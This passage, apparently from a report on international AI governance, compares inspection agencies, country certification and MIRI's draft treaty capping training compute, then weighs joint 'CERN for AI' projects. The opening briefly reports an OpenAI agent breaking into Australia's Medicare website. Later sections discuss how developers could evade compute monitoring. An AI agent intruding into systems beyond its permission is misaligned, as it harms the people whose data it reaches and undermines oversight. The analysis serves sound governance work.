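A similar rule for AI would have helped Australia after OpenAI's agent broke into its Medicare website. Once the company reported the breach, Australia could have demanded that inspectors examine the model and the records of its runs, and the United States could not lawfully have turned them away. With the same time limit as the chemical rules, the inspectors would have had 84 hours on site unless the host agreed to more.

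But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Several governments accused Syria of hiding chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, but none asked for one. A state may fear that its rival will demand an inspection in return, or that the team will find nothing and the suspect will claim to be innocent. The rule may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

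By 2023, OPCW inspectors had used the convention's routine procedures to verify the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, drew on such experience in their TIME essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

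### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the rival design, an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than developers. The group of twelve who wrote it included two Microsoft employees. The organization would examine whether a country had written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Other members would restrict trade in AI with uncertified countries. The proposal excludes military AI, which the group expected to be much harder to regulate.

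Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control. It can also arrange help for governments that do badly in these audits. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to train its officials.

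ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so the pressure to comply comes from countries that airlines want to fly to. In 2021 the US aviation regulator, which makes its own assessments, found that Mexico did not meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the regulator found in 2023 that Mexico met the standards again.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of that improvement. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' laws against money laundering and publicly lists the countries that fall short. The share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that outside pressure can change laws, though a country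 can pass a good law and still catch few launderers.

### One developer, from licence to export

Suppose a company in Toronto wants to train a frontier model and sell it to Japanese hospitals. Under the certification plan, it would go through these steps:

1. Canada earns its certificate. Parliament adopts the international standards and sets up a regulator, and the organisation confirms that the regulator can do its job.
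2. The company obtains a licence by showing that its systems are secure and that it followed the rules on earlier models.
3. The data centre it uses needs a licence as well, if it has more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It must turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.
4. Before training, the company tells the Canadian regulator which data, methods and hardware it will use. The company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, and the regulator can check that the training really took place on the declared hardware.
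5. When the model is ready, the regulator sets conditions on who may use it and how the company must protect it from theft.
6. Japan allows the sale because every country in the product's supply chain has a certificate.

If Canada's regulator stopped enforcing the rules, Canada could lose its certificate. The Toronto company would then be unable to sell to the hospitals, even if it had done nothing wrong, and might have trouble importing chips. The company would therefore have good reason to lobby for a competent regulator.

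A country such as Kenya might not be able to afford a regulator of this kind. It could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, while Kenyan law set the penalties.

### How much trade it takes

This pressure works only if the countries that demand a certificate make up enough of the market. Suppose lax rules save a country's AI developers $2 billion a year, and they earn $10 billion a year in profit abroad. If the countries that demand a certificate account for a tenth of those profits, the developers lose $1 billion by staying uncertified and are still better off with lax rules. They lose more than they save once those countries account for over a fifth of the profits.

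Each importing country may also be tempted to keep buying cheap uncertified AI and leave other countries to apply the pressure. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Japan, for example, would risk losing its own certificate if it admitted uncertified models. They concede that such an agreement could unravel if one or two key markets left.

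The two designs differ mainly in how much they trust national regulators:

| | Agency that inspects developers | Agency that certifies countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters the company? | International inspectors | The country's own regulator |
| Who sees its trade secrets? | International staff | Mainly domestic officials |
| Who punishes a violation? | The Security Council, if the agency copies the IAEA | The home country, or its trading partners if it fails to act |
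| How might it fail? | A state refuses entry, or a veto blocks sanctions | A regulator goes easy on its own companies |

Aviation has had this last kind of failure. Other countries had largely accepted the US regulator's approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, but that regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI organisation that relied on American officials to supervise OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would run the same risk. Belfield regards the two designs as ends of a spectrum, and a certifying body could reduce the risk by sending its own staff on some inspections.

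ICT4Peace (2026) prefers bank supervision as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, states kept control of their own banking rules but agreed on extra safeguards for the few banks whose collapse could endanger the whole system. Frontier AI also has only a few companies of that importance. But the Basel Committee, which writes the banking standards, relies on its members to put them into law, and the United States had not fully adopted the committee's 2017 package eight years later.

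### Who would vote, and who would pay

*Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, would give an agency a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the other ten would go to countries elected by region for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and a majority could approve a challenge inspection, so no single state could veto one.

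Requiring eight of the 15 members to vote for an inspection is an improvement on the Security Council, but it is weaker than the chemical weapons rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of members vote to stop it. On a 15-member body, that would take 12 votes, so four supporters would be enough for the inspection to go ahead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give its council more power. The council would approve challenge inspections, appoint the agency's head and adopt the budget, and it could veto its technical body's recommendations. Only council members would pay into the regular budget, and they would decide how to divide the cost. This would spare poor countries the expense, but the inspectors would depend on funding from the governments that control their work.

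In the organisation that China has proposed, by contrast, members would first seek consensus and, if that failed, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, according to Magliveras (2026). Two-thirds of the members would have to attend. In an organisation with 30 members, 14 could therefore carry a decision at a meeting of 20.

Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for advanced nuclear states. The board would also include other countries, technical experts and civil society. Reserved seats could pass to other countries as they caught up. They left open whether the organisation should belong to the UN, be an independent nonprofit or combine public and private members.

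Salaries could make an AI inspectorate expensive. Paying 300 specialists $1 million a year each, a salary leading AI companies can easily match, would cost $300 million a year, more than the IAEA spends on all its nuclear verification.

### Can inspectors tell whether a model is safe?

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb, and plans its inspections around that figure. AI has no comparable measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent". An agency that copied the IAEA's structure would still lack the measurements that make the IAEA's findings credible.

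Belfield replies that training a model is a physical process, even if the model itself is intangible. Frontier training needs huge data centres, scarce chips and as much electricity as a city, and only five to ten companies can afford it. This answers the objection for large training runs, which inspectors could find and perhaps stop, but it doesn't help them judge whether the resulting model is safe or find copies of it afterwards. Belfield accepts that the case for the agency weakens if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make huge data centres unnecessary.

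Because AI safety standards are still immature, an international agency has reason to start by inspecting developers' procedures. Inspectors do not need a complete science of AI safety to check whether a developer records what its agents do, reviews those records promptly and reports break-ins. Such checks might have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach. But a company could pass all these checks and still release a dangerous model.

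### Private companies and slow agencies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the debate, lists two other common criticisms, that private companies play a leading role in AI and that the technology moves faster than institutions can respond. The first is fairly easy to answer, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants. A state that signs a safeguards agreement must make its companies admit the inspectors.

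Speed is a much more serious problem. The IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to produce the Additional Protocol, and Belfield thought building the AI institutions might take "years or decades". An agency built at that pace would come too late to stop the swarms of AI agents that Amodei feared within a year.

The certification plan is somewhat faster, since national regulators could act against a company without waiting for an international vote. Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, and a few countries could begin before the rest agreed. Neither the six-month target nor an early start would speed up the research needed to write good standards.

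### Secrets

A developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who learned them could pass them to a rival or a foreign government. The fear of such leaks is reasonable, since newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government.

Trager and colleagues would have domestic officials visit the companies, so that most secrets stay within the country. For information the international staff must have, they point to the IAEA, which restricts intelligence shared by governments to a few people, has them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. They still expect states to withhold some information that would help to set better standards. For example, if a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, inspectors would need to know so they could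 adjust their thresholds, but the company's government would want to keep the method secret.

### States that refuse entry

Nuclear inspections mostly constrain states without nuclear weapons. The NPT does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, and they admit the IAEA only to civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the leading powers instead, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

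President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Withholding chips would not change his mind, since American companies design the best ones. Trade restrictions would hurt US developers, but the countries imposing them would also lose access to some of the world's best models.

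Powerful states sometimes accept inspectors to get something from others. President Lyndon Johnson wanted West Germany and other industrial countries to sign the NPT, but they complained that it would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. In 1967 he offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. A US president who wanted inspectors in Chinese data centres might offer to open American ones too. Mark Robinson's 2025 plan for an International AI Agency, described in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, starts with negotiations between the United States and China and aims to have a first version of the agency running by 2028.

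An international agency can inspect sites even where statehood is disputed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a member of the IAEA but admits its inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. This arrangement works because Taiwan is willing to let the inspectors in, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites it as a precedent for AI.

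## How would a treaty that caps or halts AI development work?

A treaty that caps AI development would limit the computing power that anyone may use, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how many calculations went into training a frontier model, but have no reliable way to tell whether the model is safe. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published in November 2025. MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

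### Four limits

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The draft sets three limits on training and one on hardware:

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A larger training run needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may give an existing model more additional training than this |
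| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run |
| 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Any larger group of chips must be in a registered and monitored building |

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement repeats all four figures, and the July 2026 conference version has the same cap.

The cap is far below what leading developers already use. By 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and a run of 10^24 FLOP cost around $1 million. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but a developer can measure that only after training, when it may be too late. In their view danger lies ahead, but nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model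 needs, so they admit that even the low cap is a gamble.

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP. It must first show its code and data to the agreement's technical body. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. It can also exempt some kinds of work, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, even from the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

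### Why a treaty would count chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the length of a training run is:

time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips and about five years on 16. MIRI estimates 12 days and two years because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which the chips do faster.

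The draft requires both a register of chips and checks on what the registered chips are doing. A government cannot see from outside that a rival is training a model, and the finished model does not reliably show how much computing power went into it. But if every group of more than 16 chips is supervised, a developer evading supervision needs years to reach the cap. The checks are needed because a registered data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in seven hours.

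A developer might instead spread the work over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could finish in 18 days if the connections between them did not slow it, and the chips would cost about $50 million. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one group, wherever they are, but enforcing the rule would still require detecting them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent advances could make frontier-scale training possible on scattered hardware and argues that regulators must be able to detect it.

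### How a fixed cap wears away

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins would become steadily easier to train in secret:

| Years after the start | FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
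| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week |

During the fifth year, the computing power needed to train the model falls below 10^22 FLOP, and anyone may train it without telling the inspectors. The decline may be much faster. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take a little over a year.

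Newer chips make a secret cluster harder to find because they need less space and electricity to do the same work. They do not increase the total computing power allowed under the draft, which counts a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two chips. If the treaty simply counted chips, the computing power allowed would grow as chips got faster.

To slow this erosion, the draft also restricts research. States would ban or supervise work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The closest precedent is a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it.

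Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's team thinks this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. The team concedes that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

This plan also assumes that people do the research, and events have already weakened it on this point. In August 2025, MIRI's team judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much themselves. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. A registered data centre that trains nothing could now be doing forbidden research by running the models it already has. The draft acknowledges that governments would then have to control how developers run models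 as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive.

### Two governments in charge

MIRI's November 2025 draft replaces the earlier version's 15-seat council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. Either can also veto the technical body's actions. The head of that body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Other countries may join the agreement and perhaps negotiate a council seat later.

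MIRI chose this design because no cap can work without the United States and China, and because a small council can respond quickly when the technology changes. But a surprise inspection needs the council's consent, so China could block a visit to a Chinese site and the United States could block a visit to an American one. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, surprise inspections go ahead by default. To compensate, MIRI's draft lets both governments use their own spies and satellites, and forbids members to interfere with satellites or hide forbidden work from them.

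Leaving the treaty would be difficult on paper. A country must give 12 months' notice and, under the other members' supervision, remove or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The United States seems very unlikely to do this in front of Chinese inspectors if it has decided that the agreement endangers it. MIRI's team mentions a stronger option, in which each government installs switches that can shut down the other's data centres, but leaves it out of the draft.

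### What inspectors could detect

MIRI's team expects governments to find the largest data centres on the first day, those with more than 1,000 H100s within ten days, and those with more than 100 within 100 days. Finding the smallest groups of chips covered by the rules could take two years. This conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives members 120 days to register everything.

The main methods vary a good deal in what they can detect and how soon governments could use them:

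| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Sites with roughly 10,000 H100s or more | Usable now |
| Sales records | Who bought chips legally, even in small numbers | Usable now |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether a site holds the chips its owner declared | Usable once states admit them |
| Slow cables between chips | That the chips can run models but not train large ones | Under study in 2026 |
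| Recorders on a data centre's cables | Whether its work matches what the operator declared | Proposed in 2026 |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip is doing, from a distance | Two to five years away, by a 2024 estimate |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Usable now, but unreliable |

Slow cables between chips would limit training because chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Existing services would mostly keep working, but a training method that needs less communication could get around the limit.

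In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a recorder on every cable into or out of a data centre. Each recorder would store a short digital fingerprint of the data that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint, and the operator could not substitute other data because it would not match. A separate facility would check the data without exposing the operator's secrets. Neither government would have to trust a chip that the other had made.

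None of this equipment is in routine use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that several such measures might take about a year to put in place, and that developers might need at least another year to get around them. The second estimate holds only if AI does not speed up the research. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) focuses on equipment that governments could add quickly to existing data centres. It is still a working paper, meant to find out whether other researchers agree on the basic approach.

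Inspectors would find it even harder to check what a model can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods reports that AI abilities are outpacing evaluators' tests, and that existing chips may not be secure against a well-funded state. This favours capping computing power over regulating abilities, at least for now.

*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. By MIRI's estimates, this point is well above the draft's limit of 16 chips. MIRI thinks data centres with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects trouble with those below 100. It admits that groups of 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

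### How much cheating a cap can survive

MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government hid 1,000 of them, it could exceed the cap in a month and might never be caught.

However, a model trained just past the cap would still be far from superintelligence. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, would take about eight years. With 10,000 chips it would take nine and a half months, but satellites would probably detect a site of that size. A low cap thus gives other governments time to discover cheating before the model becomes dangerous. Better algorithms shorten that time, so the research ban matters a great deal, and its weakness is more worrying than a few missing chips.

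Military computers are a bigger gap. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own data centres with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft would give such sites less physical inspection and more automatic monitoring. A government could therefore hide a forbidden project most easily at these sites, where the checks rely most on unfinished technology. MIRI's team defends the exception as a way to make the agreement acceptable to states, but concedes that others may find it unfair.

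### Countries that stay outside

Under the draft, the main pressure on countries that don't join is that members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. This is plausible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Countries would also have a reason to join, since members could buy chips and run them under supervision. But China's own chip industry is growing, so this pressure works best if China is already a member.

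In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who wrote the draft with three others, cites earlier treaties as models, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members stopped buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, then stopped selling to them, and later restricted imports of goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the treaty were exempt from the restrictions if they could prove they were following its rules. Richer members also set up a fund that helped poorer ones pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

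Trade pressure was only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so a country that gave up the old chemicals could still have refrigerators. There is no substitute for a more capable AI model, and a government that expects one to bring military superiority may accept heavy trade losses. The protocol is therefore a better guide to winning over small and medium-sized states than to restraining a superpower. MIRI's draft could copy the protocol's fund as well as its trade rules, since paying a country to join is often easier than punishing it for staying out.

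Sanctions that bind every country have to come from the UN Security Council. They need nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them to protect itself or an ally. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended their work. The Council therefore cannot punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

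Under the draft, members may appeal to the Council but need not wait for it to act, so a veto cannot block them. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre, normally only after milder measures have failed. The member must limit harm to civilians, explain its aims in public and stop when the threat is over. The other members promise not to retaliate.

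That promise does not bind a country that never signed. The UN Charter, which takes priority over other treaties, allows force only with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack. MIRI's team argues that self-defence may require acting first against a threat as large and fast as superintelligence. States have not generally accepted such arguments. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

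The two-member council would also review each attack afterwards, but it could act only by consensus. The United States and China could apparently each block a finding against their own air strikes, which would recreate the veto the draft was meant to avoid.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving humanity would justify limited military action and even war, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But a strike that destroys a facility can also leave the attacker knowing less about what the other side is doing. A year after the strike on Iran, international inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

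### A pause that waits for a warning

A less drastic treaty would let development continue until tests found something dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* describes such a scheme for AI developers:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers pause too.
4. They investigate the danger before work resumes.

In one version, the law requires both the tests and the pause, and a treaty could oblige states to pass such laws. If tests found that a model in Shenzhen could design a new virus, companies in California would then have to stop similar work too.

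Governments would find it easier to sign a treaty that halts development only when a model fails a safety test, because it would require little of them until a danger appears. They also wouldn't have to guess how many FLOP are too many. But the treaty would depend on tests that evaluators have not yet mastered, and a developer that expects a failed test to halt the whole industry has a reason not to test thoroughly. MIRI's team adds that the dangerous model would already exist when the pause began. Thieves could copy it, and governments would have to control its use as well as stop developers from building its successors.

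A triggered pause would need most of the same systems as a cap. Without a register of chips, neither the United States nor China could check that the other had stopped. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore build the register now and argue about the cap later. MIRI suggests a similar route, in which the two governments would first track chips at home and promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

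In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a bleak 2025 forecast about superintelligence, proposed another softer aim. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to slow research to delay superintelligence until 2040, because it thinks people can postpone the technology but not prevent it. A date is easier to explain than a FLOP limit, but nobody can know in advance whether the world will be ready by then.

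### Miotti's case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an outright ban on superintelligence in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the magazine Persuasion on 24 June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement with verification. Like MIRI, he relies on the narrow supply chain for chips and on the size of data centres, which analysts have tracked with freely available satellite images. He warns that within a few years the necessary resources may become too small to monitor.

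The essay argues for a ban but specifies no voting rules or limit on computing power, and it does not explain how officials would tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. MIRI's draft addresses that last problem by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Miotti had already worked on such details when co-writing *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed banning AI systems above a set amount of computing power.

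Miotti's enforcement is milder than MIRI's. He mentions export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, but not air strikes. To show that rivals can reach a deal, he points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is better evidence for deterrence than for prohibition, because nine countries now have them. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent even one country from building superintelligence, which is a much harder standard to meet.

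### What a halt would cost

MIRI's team acknowledges several drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, damage to financial markets and the end of the American lead, but says that existing models would stay available and narrow tools could still improve. This would preserve much of today's benefits but would not provide the treatments or scientific discoveries that only more capable general models could have produced.

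The team mainly argues that no government would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. Many experts have given estimates close to that for AI, but a risk of that size can justify a halt only if the halt greatly reduces it. If safety research made no progress during a 20-year halt and somebody then built superintelligence anyway, people would have lost two decades of benefits and would still face most of the risk.

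*AI pause will likely backfire* predicts roughly that. It argues that safety research can hardly be separated from work on better AI, and that safety researchers made poor progress before 2020, when they had no capable models to study. The comparison is less persuasive now, because researchers could spend years studying today's models, which are far more capable than any they had then. But they could not test their methods on the more powerful systems they were trying to make safe. Others hope that AI will soon do the safety research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. MIRI's team answers that a model capable of solving the problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

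The draft also gives the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power over everyone else. A country such as Kenya would have no vote on the cap, would need their approval for a medium-sized training run, and could lawfully be attacked under the agreement if it tried to build superintelligence. Governments would also monitor researchers and data centres at home, and an authoritarian ruler could abuse that power. MIRI's team replies that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a government that doubts it may see the agreement as a way for two rich countries to keep a technology to themselves.

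The agreement has no end date. MIRI's team suggests lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have had years of success and broadly agree that their methods work. But the United States and China would both have to consent, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as holding back a rival that would gain more from ending it.

Browne (2026), writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that all governments should be able to agree on a ban, since none gains from a technology that nobody can control. The historian Niall Ferguson is less hopeful, and in June saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). MIRI's team accepts that the political will does not yet exist, but notes that this can change quickly after a crisis or a near miss. A government that waits for such an event will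 then need the chip register almost at once, and the inspection equipment could take another year.

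## Should states build advanced AI together?

States could also build frontier AI themselves, in a laboratory they own together. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but use the name for three different projects. One would only study safety, another would compete with the AI companies, and the most ambitious would have an exclusive right to build the most advanced systems. A budget the size of CERN's could pay for the safety research, but not for a frontier developer.

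### Three projects with one name

Gary Marcus, an American scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wants safety research on a scale beyond any one company or country. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, discusses this idea in its assessment of a CERN for AI. The AI Safety Project outlined by Ho and colleagues is one version of it, and would let companies keep building frontier models.

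Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Germany, has described a CERN for AI as a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world. A public laboratory could build its own models, so governments and universities would depend less on a few companies. The closest design to this in Ho and colleagues' paper is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which might develop models for communities that commercial developers neglect.

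The philosopher William MacAskill proposes the exclusive version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries led by the United States would found a project to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would ban frontier training outside it. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's. He published the plan as unfinished work and supports it only tentatively.

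| | Safety research centre | Public developer | Exclusive project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it build frontier models? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May companies still build them? | Yes | Yes | Only with its permission |
| What does it need most? | Access to companies' models | Enough money to keep up | Control over everyone else's training |
| Where is it set out? | AI Safety Project | Frontier AI Collaborative | MacAskill's plan |

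### What CERN's budget would buy

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has about 25members. Each member has one vote and sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and one its scientists. A simple majority settles most questions. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget, but it has the same vote as Estonia. Chatham House thinks this structure protects CERN from capture and prevents any one state from abusing its position.

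CERN's large members can accept equal votes because little power is at stake. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. A government that paid a fifth of the cost of a joint laboratory to build superintelligence would probably want more than one vote in 25, and no member could safely let that laboratory publish everything.

CERN spends around 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or very roughly $1.5 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, and it sold another $94 billion in shares the following month. The amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and CERN's annual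 budget would cover about eight days of those payments. Reports on the October version gave lower totals, such as $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), perhaps because they included different contracts. Even the lowest total is almost 400 times CERN's annual budget.

This gap means that a public developer of CERN's size could not keep up with the leading companies, though a much larger one might. The $70.7 billion is well under 0.2% of the yearly output of the nine countries in MacAskill's plan, and a developer that sold its models could earn some of the money back. But MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and he admits that governments might find it hard to put that much into one project.

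The safety research centre is affordable. With CERN's budget, it could pay 500 specialists $1 million each and still have $1 billion a year for computing. Its main problem is that companies own the models it needs to study. Chatham House warns that unless the law obliges companies to share information, the centre would depend on their goodwill and learn of new dangers late. Researchers might also prefer to work at the companies, where they can watch a frontier model being developed. Ho and colleagues doubted whether it was worth drawing safety researchers away from frontier laboratories.

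A shared centre could still do things that no company can do alone, such as comparing competitors' models under the same conditions. It could also publish tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Chatham House calls the idea credible but warns that it may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". Expense is the least convincing objection if the centre only studies safety. Lack of access to models is a more serious obstacle, but national laws could remove it.

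### How INTELSAT combined a treaty with a business

A joint developer would need far more capital than CERN and would expect to earn a return on it. INTELSAT, which governments set up in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites, is a closer precedent than CERN. It was based on a treaty, like other international organisations, but its members were also investors.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). President John F. Kennedy announced a global satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech in which he proposed landing on the moon. The Soviet Union had just put the first person in space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites and wanted a quick victory. The government could have left the work to AT&T, which dominated American telephony, but the company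 had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company whose board included three directors appointed by the president.

The United States negotiated only with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the United Nations, where it expected poorer countries to demand one vote per country. The talks took two years. The treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it agreed to pay. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. Members owned the satellites in the same proportions, and COMSAT managed them.

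If members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority was enough for ordinary decisions, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. If 60 days passed without agreement, 8.5 points were enough for some of these. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could then outvote all of Europe. Later members together could receive at most 17% of the votes, which kept the American share above 50%.

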